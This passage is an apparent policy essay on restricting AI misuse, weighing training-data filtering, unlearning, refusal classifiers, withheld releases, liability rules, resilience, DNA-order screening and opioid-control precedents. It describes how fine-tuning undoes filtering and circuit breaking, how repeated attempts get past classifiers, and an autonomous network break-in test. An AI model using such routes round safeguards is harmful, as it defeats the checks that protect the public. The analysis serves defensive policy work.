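For exploits, screening is clearly better than blocking everyone. For virus design, screening has a much better ratio, but blocking everyone is still the better choice because the tenth of misuse that screening lets through does more harm than all the honest use is worth. This is the best argument for controlling the capability itself, but it depends on having methods for restricting a model that stop nearly all misuse. If blocking everyone also stopped only 90 per cent of misuse, its net gain would be 8,900, and screening would be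 slightly better.

Anderljung and Hazell concede that capability restrictions are "often a blunt tool", and warn that if academics lose access to the best models, society loses some of its ability to scrutinise them. They would accept losing all use of a few products, such as DeepNude, an app that used AI to undress people in photographs.

Anderljung and Hazell's hardest case is a drug-discovery program called MegaSyn, which normally penalises molecules likely to be toxic. In 2021 two researchers reversed that setting and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 MacBook. It produced over 40,000 toxins, some with a higher predicted lethality than known chemical weapons. Anderljung and Hazell would put such programs behind a controlled service that filters out very toxic compounds, with an approval process for people who need them. That is largely a delivery control, and they think checks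 on chemical suppliers probably matter even more.

### Filtering the training data

The most complete way to restrict a model is to keep it from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on open-weight models. They trained several models from scratch, each with the same architecture and 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion *tokens* (words or parts of words). For some of the models, they filtered material related to biological weapons out of the training text.

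The filter first searched each document for terms drawn from 24,453 documents on risky biology. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up over 90 per cent of the total. A small classifier could then check the rest and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, or 8.42 per cent of documents in the main phase of training. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase and removed about half as many documents there as the strict version did. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

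To measure the effect, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge close to the dangerous kind, such as virology techniques. A model could score 46 per cent on the original questions by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four options. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder test in which the model being tested never saw the options side by side.

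The filtered models scored at about chance level on the harder test. On the multiple-choice test they scored lower than the unfiltered model, as intended, though models treated after training scored even lower. The researchers saw no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading outside biology. That is good for the hospital's letter-writer, but it doesn't show how much a biology student would lose.

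The researchers then tried to teach the models what they had missed. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller body of text, and anyone who has the weights can do it. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens, which the University of Oxford (2025) equates to up to 25,000 papers. That was over ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training had withstood. But each attack took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. A well-funded group could afford much more computing time, and the experiment doesn't show how long the filter would remain effective against a longer attack.

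A filter also can't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well once the prompt included a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model adds little. This argument is convincing when the user needs a single fact, but less so when a strong model could turn many technical papers into a plan.

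The drug control closest to filtering training data is the limit on pseudoephedrine. A laboratory that lacks a chemical can't get it by reasoning, but some researchers suspect that very capable biological models could use the related material that remains to infer what a filter removed.

### Whether filtering can be made precise and durable

Later work has tried to remove less useful text and to make the removal last. Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so discarding whole documents loses useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens instead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. The largest had 1.8 billion weights, which is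 still small, and the trend may not continue.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with suppression. Training normally adjusts a model's weights so that it predicts text better, but at intervals they adjusted the weights in the opposite direction for the subject they wanted to suppress. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. To bring their model of 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as when the model had only been filtered. This is a large improvement, though on a small model, and stronger suppression meant the researchers had to watch more closely for damage to what they wanted to keep.

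Results for biological models are less encouraging. These models learn from protein or genome sequences, so a developer can leave out those of viruses that infect people, for example. The makers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms, and the model then did badly on tasks about human viruses. But other researchers, cited in the protein study, found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on the excluded genomes could improve some of its dual-use capabilities. The protein study trained models of several sizes with different levels of filtering and measured how much computing it took to recover what each had lost. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in October 2026 that filtering in open-weight protein models was effective and selective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning".

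Sequence models and language models may differ because the data filtered out of a sequence model is compact and often public, whereas a language model would have to relearn a whole field. Filtering stops most unskilled users but not a determined biologist with computing power, who is also one of the people most able to use the answer.

There is also a political objection. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a keyword filter that removes bioweapons papers can as easily remove a historical event, and anyone who manipulates public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing. A model that never learned about a massacre gives users no sign that anything was withheld, whereas a refusal does. This is a weak objection to leaving out laboratory methods for viruses, but it is a reason to let outsiders inspect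 what a developer removes.

### Removing knowledge after training

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so developers would prefer to remove knowledge from one they already have, which is usually called *unlearning*. O'Brien and colleagues tested a version called circuit breaking, in which further training scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics and leaves its other processing unchanged.

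Circuit breaking works well until someone alters the model. It suppressed knowledge better than filtering did on the multiple-choice questions. It also made the model worse at using a dangerous passage in the prompt, which filtering fails to do. But it quickly stopped working under further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapts the model to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can consistently undo earlier methods of this kind within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. This is probably because most fine-tuning changes a model only superficially and leaves its underlying knowledge intact.

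The two methods work better together because each covers some of the other's weaknesses, but no combination in *Deep Ignorance* withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. The researchers also trained a model on false information about biological threats, hoping to obscure the true information. This helped little and often raised the model's score on the dangerous questions, perhaps because it made the model more familiar with the subject.

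Unlearning is therefore a poor safeguard for open-weight models. It is more useful for a model that stays on the company's servers, where customers can't retrain it freely. But the company can also protect that model with refusals and classifiers, which it can adjust much more quickly.

### Refusals and classifiers

Refusals and classifiers leave the knowledge in the model and judge requests mainly by their text, so they have trouble distinguishing the hospital's request from the ransom gang's. Early filters also made cruder mistakes. In 2023, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 rejected a request for a picture of Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat.

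Classifiers have improved a good deal since. In January 2025 Anthropic published results from an automated test with 10,000 attempts to get forbidden help, mainly with weapons. Its model alone refused 14 per cent of them, and adding classifiers raised the share stopped to over 95 per cent. The classifiers also blocked an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary conversations and required about 24 per cent more computing. A newer version, described in January 2026, blocked about 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic and needed far less computing.

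When nearly all users are honest, even a low false-alarm rate can block more honest requests than attempts at misuse. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse. Out of a million requests, classifiers with the 2025 rates would stop about 96 of the 100 attempts and also block about 3,800 honest requests. At the 2026 false-alarm rate, they would block about 500 honest requests. That is probably justified if the forbidden subject is nerve agents. Classifiers would do much worse in security work, where honest professionals routinely send the same requests as criminals.

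AISI reported in February 2026 that testers still get past even the strongest defences. A 95 per cent block rate also protects less than it seems to, because someone who fails can try again. Anderljung and Hazell suggest looking at a user's behaviour over many requests, which would catch some of the people who keep trying. They add that such checks work best when users don't know the details, much as speed cameras do when drivers don't know where they are. That secrecy is hard to reconcile with the demand that outsiders should be able to inspect a company's safeguards.

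### Withholding the model

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can keep the weights private, decline to offer the model to the public, or put off training it. A result from December 2026 shows why a company might do so.

AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy to see whether AI models could break into a well-defended target without human help. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberate weak path for a model to find, and it followed many of the practices security experts recommend. AISI spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*.

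| OpenAI model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A model had first completed AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network only in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network while the models worked and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended.

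AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what a thief with a copy of the weights could do, and perhaps a user who got past every safeguard, rather than what a member of the public can do. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models reach the company's "Critical" level. OpenAI defines this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November with that rating, and relies on refusals, classifiers and access rules to keep customers from using this capability.

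It is hard to see what a filter would take out to remove this capability, though the argument for removing it seems strong at first. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier tests. Good engineers use the same skills. A developer can leave out papers on a particular virus and keep the rest of biology, but a model that can't investigate a strange system and write code to test its ideas would be a poor programmer. For hacking, a developer's realistic options are probably to guard the capability or not release the model.

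In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The existing classifiers fell short of what Amodei thinks stronger models need, according to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

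Amodei announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment (how well it follows its users' intentions and human values) and better protect its weights (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

The release pause is evidence for both sides. It shows that a developer can act on a whole model at once, without judging individual customers. It also shows that one of the companies with the most experience of classifiers doesn't think they are good enough for the next models. But the pause lasts only until the classifiers improve. Amodei considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, so in this plan withholding gives the other safeguards time to improve and doesn't replace them.

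### What defenders lose

One objection to removing a capability is that the hospital loses it along with the ransom gang. Anderljung and Hazell accept that offensive capabilities often help defence too, because a system that finds software flaws also lets the software's owners fix them. Amodei expects the same AI systems to be among the best tools against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If honest developers remove these capabilities and a criminal gets them elsewhere, defenders are worse off than if the developers had left them in.

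Researchers have proposed ways around this. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to train a model so that chosen knowledge is confined to certain weights, which the developer can then delete. One training run yields two models, a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everybody else. The paper tests this only on small models and with harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge, such as Spanish, and it predicts that the reduced model will still use dangerous information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler arrangement for a model on the company's own servers. The developer filters the training data, then lets trusted users' copies consult a database of the missing material. This relies on the filter's main weakness, which is that a filtered model can still use information it is given.

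Both proposals would let a vaccine researcher keep working. But both again require a gatekeeper to decide who gets the full version or the database, and an approved user can misuse either or pass on the access. Their advantage is that they limit what everyone else can get. An ordinary customer who defeats a refusal or a classifier has the whole capability, while a reduced model leaves that customer much less to find, as it does anyone who steals only the reduced weights.

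How much defenders lose when a capability is removed also depends on the field. Very few people have a legitimate reason to use a model to make a virus more transmissible, and most of them work in laboratories that a company could identify. Defenders against viruses mostly need vaccines, tests and good ventilation, and a model can help with much of that even if it can't help make a dangerous virus. In computer security, finding a flaw is the first step in both attacking and repairing a system, and thousands of organisations have to do it every week. The case for removing the capability is therefore much stronger for biological weapons than for hacking.

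## The case for punishing misuse and protecting targets

Filtered training data and access tiers both restrict people who have done nothing wrong. The hospital's security team has to fill in forms, or loses a tool, because a ransom gang might ask for the same help. A third view is that the law should punish the gang when it attacks rather than restrict models, while governments and firms make hospitals harder to attack.

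### Leaving the tool alone

Perault (2025) makes the legal half of this case in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Perault compares AI to a hammer. Someone who hurts a person with a hammer is liable for it, and lawmakers don't write a separate code for hammer makers. Perault adds that the protocols carrying web pages and email developed without regulatory duties, but anyone who used them to break the law was still liable. On this view, existing law already covers most harm done with AI, including fraud and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Prosecutors may need technical training to bring such cases, and agencies may need to share information.

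Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, so it has money at stake. Much of Perault's essay is about startups that can't afford the lawyers and engineers that rules on model-building would require. That cost is real, but lawmakers could exempt small developers and still regulate large ones. The essay's history is also selective. Some AI capabilities may be like hammers, but others may be more like morphine, and for more than a century American law has controlled who may handle morphine without waiting for each handler to hurt someone.

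The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objects to making developers liable for misuse. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, he argued that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody uses it for harm, any more than the developer of a web browser or calculator can. He said that if creators were liable, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. His argument is persuasive for open-weight models, whose developers don't know who is running a copy, but weaker for hosted services, whose operators can see the requests.

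Regulation can also require care without requiring a guarantee of safety. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid disasters. The governor vetoed it in 2024.

John deVadoss, writing in IEEE Spectrum in February 2026, also argued for regulating uses rather than models. But deVadoss wants AI services to check identities and restrict access to capabilities, which are both delivery controls. Someone can therefore oppose licences for models and still want controls at the point of access.

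### Conduct, use and delivery

"Regulating use" can mean two things, which the policy analyst Dean Ball distinguished in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. A conduct rule bans an act, such as theft, whatever tool the thief uses. A use rule governs a particular application of AI, such as policing or insurance. The table adds delivery rules for comparison.

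| Kind of rule | What triggers it | When it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Someone commits an offence, with any tool | Usually afterwards | Police arrest the ransom gang for extortion |
| Use | Someone applies AI to a regulated purpose | Before and during that use | A hospital must assess an AI system that ranks emergency patients |
| Delivery | Someone seeks a capability | Before anyone has done harm | An AI company checks who wants an exploit |

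Perault mostly wants conduct rules. Howard wants use rules for high-risk fields such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

A court applying a conduct rule judges what someone did, while a company applying a delivery rule has to guess what an applicant will do, so it will turn away some honest people. Police can sometimes arrest people for planning a crime, but only if they learn of the plan in time.

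Punishment can also prevent harm by deterring people. In a simple model, an offender who weighs costs against gains will hold back if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *F* is what the punishment would cost the offender, and *G* is the expected gain. Suppose a gang expects $50,000 from an attack and has a 1 in 200 chance of conviction. The punishment would have to be as bad for the gang as losing $10 million. Doubling the chance of conviction would halve that figure. The research that Curl and Rozenshtein cite, which found that certainty deters more than severity, suggests that Perault's trained prosecutors would do more good than longer sentences. Neither would do much about a gang whose government won't hand it over.

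### Protecting what attackers aim at

Defences have to work against people the courts can't reach. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so their argument doesn't depend on doubts about the technology.

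In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience, a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, with *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. Nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known. They estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If someone found a much cheaper way to train models, the chokepoint could fail suddenly, and a country that had relied on it would have few other defences. Defences spread over thousands of organisations are less likely to fail together, although a flaw in software they all use can make many of them fail at once.

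Proponents' main precedent is computer security. Internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a time 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. The remedy was better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster patching and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match have also been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited from them, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

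That precedent is encouraging, but recent models go well beyond those tools. A *fuzzer*, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks, and a person then has to work out whether an attacker could use the fault. In the UK AI Security Institute's Zero Energy test, GPT-6.2 Astra carried out entire break-ins by itself. However, Anthropic found that the hard part of Project Glasswing was dealing with flaws after finding them, which is a good reason to spend more on repairs.

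Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and that restricting access to advanced AI might help in the short run. They mainly object to what they call extraordinary intervention. A measure is more extraordinary the more it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. They don't rule such measures out, but want a stronger justification for them.

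Prescription law has the first two features, since it restricts doctors and patients in advance, but Congress passed it in the ordinary way. Congress could pass a statute restricting AI access the same way. Companies' voluntary access tiers involve no government order, though the people they exclude have no vote on the rules either.

In practice, too few people pay for resilience. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, attributes this to its concentrated costs and widely spread benefits. A hospital that replaces its old computers pays the whole bill, but patients, insurers and other organisations on the same network get some of the benefit. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with a single order.

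Some private money is now available. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports a $25 billion commitment from the OpenAI Foundation. But money alone doesn't give a small water company staff who can install a fix. Until companies like this are better protected, resilience is a weak reason to drop other controls.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

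For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan look at the steps between a design and a weapon, where an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Among other measures, they propose better screening of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order from specialist suppliers or make on a benchtop machine.

The White House issued a new screening policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, sets out what a certified supplier must do:

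- run every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA) through a screening program verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)
- verify the customer
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

The program screens orders for *sequences of concern*, stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must not run any job that a verified program hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under set conditions.

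These checks are stricter than before. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the 2024 framework had suppliers screen in stretches of 200 nucleotides and choose their own software. Suppliers also vouched for themselves under the old system, but NIST will now test both them and the screening programs.

The policy's largest gap is that it binds only people and organisations that take federal money for life sciences. They must buy from certified suppliers, or they can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can buy from anyone. The equivalent in medicine would be a prescription rule that applied only to patients with government insurance. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut competitors that do.

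*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a *Science* report in which biosecurity experts described other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but thought that a determined buyer could still get around the screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy doesn't cover machines already in use, or ways of altering DNA without making it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure that NIST would get the money to do the work.

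Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Meeting the first target could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers without full screening. An attacker may need only one lax supplier, which is presumably why they also want to make it hard to tell which suppliers are lax.

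The European Commission included screening duties in its December 2025 proposal for a Biotech Act, which is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty because foreign suppliers want to sell to American customers.

Bills in both houses of Congress could extend the American rules, and NTI wants legislators to merge the bills into one law that covers every supplier. The idea has unusually wide support. Heads of major AI companies and AI sceptics both backed an open letter, republished by HEAL Security, that called for mandatory screening.

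Screening DNA orders is itself a delivery control. It checks the buyer and the product before anyone has done harm, much like the limits on buying pseudoephedrine, which can be used to make methamphetamine. So in biology, supporters of resilience also rely on a gatekeeper, but it is the DNA supplier instead of the AI company.

Ball argued for that choice in an early post on Hyperdimensional. Software spreads as easily as knowledge, he wrote, so keeping dangerous models from everyone would mean policing the internet, while DNA machines are specialised equipment that a government can regulate. He also doubted that chatbots would add much to what an attacker could find online. That doubt is now harder to defend. By 2026, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, AI developers and government institutes treated a major AI-enabled biological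 attack as a credible concern. But better AI advice makes screening DNA orders more valuable, because more people could reach the point of needing the DNA. AI also makes screening harder, since it can design unfamiliar sequences, and NTI wants NIST to test screening programs against those too.

### Whether rules on use reach too far

Far more organisations use AI than build frontier models, so rules on use can affect much more of the economy. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to jobs or to services such as banking and education. It defined "decision" broadly enough to include the smaller choices that lead up to a final one.

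A company that advertises a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment because the site's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. It might also need one for using a chatbot to draft the job description. (Ball and Ramakrishnan give this example with a small business, although they also say the bill exempted small businesses that use AI.) Such paperwork could discourage firms from harmless uses of AI while doing nothing about ransom gangs, since they won't file assessments.

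Perault can reply that this objection applies to use rules, not conduct rules. Ball made the same distinction in 2024, citing the European Union's AI Act, which bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools. A manager may lawfully read an employee's face, so Ball saw no reason to forbid using software to do it. A law against fraud applies to everyone, but honest people don't have to file anything to comply with it. Ball's objection therefore counts against Howard's position more than Perault's, and Howard could answer it with a narrower list of uses.

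A second objection is that neither kind of rule covers what happens inside an AI company. If a developer guards a dangerous model badly and a foreign government steals it, no customer has misused anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose *entity-based regulation*, which applies to large developers as organisations instead of to particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research in the previous year, or plans to this year. Such a law could address the company's security, staff vetting and use of its own models.

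They prefer this to a threshold based on the computing power used in training, because small models can be very capable. SB 1047 set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Shortly before the veto, OpenAI had released o1-mini, which almost certainly fell below that threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A company's spending changes more slowly than its technology and is easier for legislators to follow. The $1 billion threshold would also spare the startups that Perault wants to protect.

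Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI with medicines, which the law regulates product by product. A pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a widely used AI system can if its developer becomes careless. American drug control regulates substances through schedules and the people and firms that handle them through registration. AI regulation could also combine the two approaches.

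A defender of use-based rules could answer that a spending threshold misses a criminal who downloads an open-weight model and alters it for a few thousand dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws against misuse would still be needed, and they don't settle what large developers should have to do. Those duties could include running an access scheme for dangerous capabilities, so entity-based regulation could support delivery controls as easily as replace them.

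### Fraud, intimate deepfakes and a biological attack

Fraud suits the punish-and-protect approach best. A court can order a fraudster to repay the money, and banks can delay unusual transfers or check them with the customer. A company can require staff to ring back on a known number before paying an invoice, which defeats a cloned voice however good it is. Restricting general-purpose models would achieve little, because a fraudulent email can look just like an ordinary business letter. Punishment is enough for most fraud within reach of the courts, but banks and other likely targets have to provide most of the protection against gangs abroad.

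Intimate deepfakes, which are fake sexual images of real people, are a harder case because punishment is necessary but not enough. The person who shares one may be a classmate or former partner whom the police can find, so punishment can deter. But the victim can't do much to prevent the attack, and a conviction doesn't delete the copies. The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 makes publishing such images a crime and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a valid request. Removal limits the damage, but by then some people have already seen the image. Controls on supply are also easier to justify here than for fraud, because a tool made to undress people in photographs has almost no legitimate use.

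Punishment after a biological attack is not enough. Investigators may be unable to trace the attack, and an attacker who expects to die has little reason to fear prison. Better tracing would help against governments and groups that want to survive, and *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a deterrent. Vaccines and prepared hospitals would reduce deaths, and Gronvall wants more spending on both because they also help against natural epidemics. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) judges the American system structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Someone therefore has to stop the attacker beforehand, and while DNA screening remains incomplete, that is a strong reason to restrict the most dangerous biological help from AI as well.

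## Whether gatekeepers can tell legitimate users from others

An AI company that screens applicants can mistakenly admit an attacker or turn away a legitimate user, such as the hospital's security team. A hypothetical example shows how these two kinds of error add up.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for access to a model that writes exploits, and 100 of them intend to misuse it. The company's check catches 90 per cent of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 10 per cent of the rest.

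| Applicants | Admitted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious | 10 | 90 |
| 9,900 legitimate | 8,910 | 990 |

The check reduces the share of attackers among users from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 890. But it turns away 11 honest people for every attacker it stops, because honest applicants far outnumber attackers. A second, independent check of the same quality on everyone admitted would leave only one attacker but turn away another 891 honest applicants. The ten attackers who pass the first check may be tolerable if the AI is helping with hacking, but even one could be too many if it is helping with a dangerous virus.

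Repeat applications change these numbers. An attacker who applies five times under different names, with a 10 per cent chance of approval each time, has a 41 per cent chance of getting in (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>). Reapplying also helps honest people. If the 990 who were refused applied again and faced the same odds, only 99 would be refused a second time. So a company wants to make reapplying easy for someone with one real identity and hard for someone with many false ones.

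Doctors and pharmacists have been deciding for decades whether people seeking drugs are legitimate users. Most studies of these decisions count prescriptions rather than mistakes, so they give only indirect evidence of how often legitimate users are refused or others are supplied.

### Ending automatic refills of hydrocodone

Hydrocodone is an opioid that American doctors usually prescribe in a tablet with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Pharmacists filled more than 200 million opioid prescriptions in 2013, including 136 million for hydrocodone (Mezher, 2016, *Dramatic Drop in Hydrocodone Combo Prescriptions After DEA Rescheduling*). The combination tablets were in Schedule III, so patients could refill one prescription for up to six months.

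In 2004 the DEA asked the US health department whether hydrocodone combination painkillers belonged in Schedule II, and in 2008 the department said no. A panel of FDA advisers voted 19 to 10 in 2013 to move them to Schedule II, and the change took effect on 6 October 2014. From then on, patients who wanted more tablets needed a new prescription.

Three federal health officials measured the effect using a large national pharmacy database. Walley (2016) summarises their results in *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products*. Pharmacies filled 22 per cent fewer prescriptions for the combinations in the year after the change than in the year before, and dispensed 16 per cent fewer tablets.

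Prescribing was already falling slowly, so part of that drop would have happened anyway. Peter Lurie, who co-wrote the study, said in an FDA interview that the falls were 17 and 13 per cent after adjusting for the earlier trend. That still meant 905 million fewer tablets in a year. Doctors prescribed slightly more of some other opioids, but total opioid prescriptions fell by 6 per cent. Mezher reports that lost refills accounted for 73.7 per cent of the fall in hydrocodone prescriptions, so the new schedule was probably the cause.

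This is a large effect for a modest rule. The move to Schedule II made doctors decide again each time, without giving them any new information about their patients, and many patients who had been collecting refills by default stopped. But the fall in volume doesn't show that doctors got better at telling legitimate users from others. Lurie said the study didn't show which patients were affected, or whether abuse, addiction or overdoses would change.

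Doctors also adapted by writing larger prescriptions. Prescriptions fell by a larger percentage than tablets did, so the average prescription must have grown by about 5 per cent. In Michigan, patients' first prescriptions after surgery grew by the equivalent of seven tablets, but the total they received over 30 days did not clearly change.

Later research suggests that the rule affected people with an obvious medical need. Shen, Ikram and colleagues studied 52,306 older women with early-stage breast cancer in *Hydrocodone Rescheduling and Opioid Prescribing Disparities in Breast Cancer Patients* (2025). Hydrocodone use fell by 11 percentage points among those with ordinary Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, and by 17 points among minority patients who also qualified for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Use of other opioids rose significantly only among white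 patients without Medicaid, so the poorer patients seem to have been less likely to get a replacement. However, *Impact of Hydrocodone Rescheduling on Pharmaceutical Pain Management in End-of-Life Lung Cancer Patients* (2025) found no significant immediate change among the patients it covered.

After the rescheduling, some people turned to dark web markets for opioids. *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids* (Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues, 2018) tracked 31 of these markets. By July 2016 prescription opioids made up 13.7 per cent of drug sales by American vendors, compared with the 6.7 per cent that the study's model predicted without the rescheduling. The buyers could have been recreational users, or patients whose doctors had stopped prescribing. The sales data can't be used to tell these groups apart, and doctors had the same difficulty.

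An AI company could copy this rule by making approved users renew their access every few months. That would probably reduce use, and it would close accounts that nobody was watching. But the users who don't renew aren't necessarily the dangerous ones, and a criminal who makes money from the model has a good reason to renew.

### Prescription databases

A doctor who sees a patient for ten minutes can't know that four other doctors prescribed the same drug that month. Prescription drug monitoring programmes are state databases meant to solve this problem. Pharmacies report the controlled drugs they dispense, and doctors can look up a patient's history before prescribing. The number of states with such a programme grew from 16 in 2000 to 45 in 2009, according to *The effects of opioid policy changes* (Dickson-Gomez, Krechel and colleagues, 2022).

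Drug monitoring databases made little difference at first, and the simplest explanation is that few providers used them. Some early programmes limited which providers could see the records. NBER's *Do Drug Monitoring Programs Reduce the Misuse of Opioids?* explains that even without such limits, only a small share of providers looked up their patients. Some states then legally required providers to check the records.

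States that required doctors to check a prescription database had much the same technology as states that didn't, so researchers could compare them to study the effect of the requirement. *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare* (Buchmueller and Carey, 2017) found that databases significantly reduced signs of misuse among Medicare patients where checking was required, but had no effect where it wasn't. The effect was also stronger where doctors had to check in many circumstances than where they had to check only when suspicious. This makes sense, because a doctor who checks only when suspicious still relies on the judgement that the database was supposed to improve.

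The signs of misuse included getting opioids from five or more prescribers or pharmacies, and using an unusual number of prescribers or pharmacies in other states. The appendix to Buchmueller and Carey's paper lists eight states, including Kentucky, Ohio and New York, whose new duties were used to estimate the effect on these measures. The measures are only a proxy for misuse, because a very sick patient may see five specialists for good reasons, and Medicare's claims don't show what people bought with cash. The study also covers older and disabled people, who are not typical of those who buy from street dealers.

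*Opioid Prescribing Behaviors*, which covers 11 states from 2010 to 2016, reports that the rate at which patients collected drugs from multiple providers fell by at least 62 per cent in every state with data on it. With a decline that widespread, almost any new law would have seemed to work in a simple before-and-after study of one state. The comparison between kinds of database is much better evidence, and it found that records help when someone is required to read them.

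### Clinics that did not want to check

All of this applies only if the gatekeeper wants to keep the wrong people out. The doctors and clinics known as "pill mills" dispensed large amounts of pain medication knowing that customers would misuse it or sell it on, so better records would not have improved their decisions.

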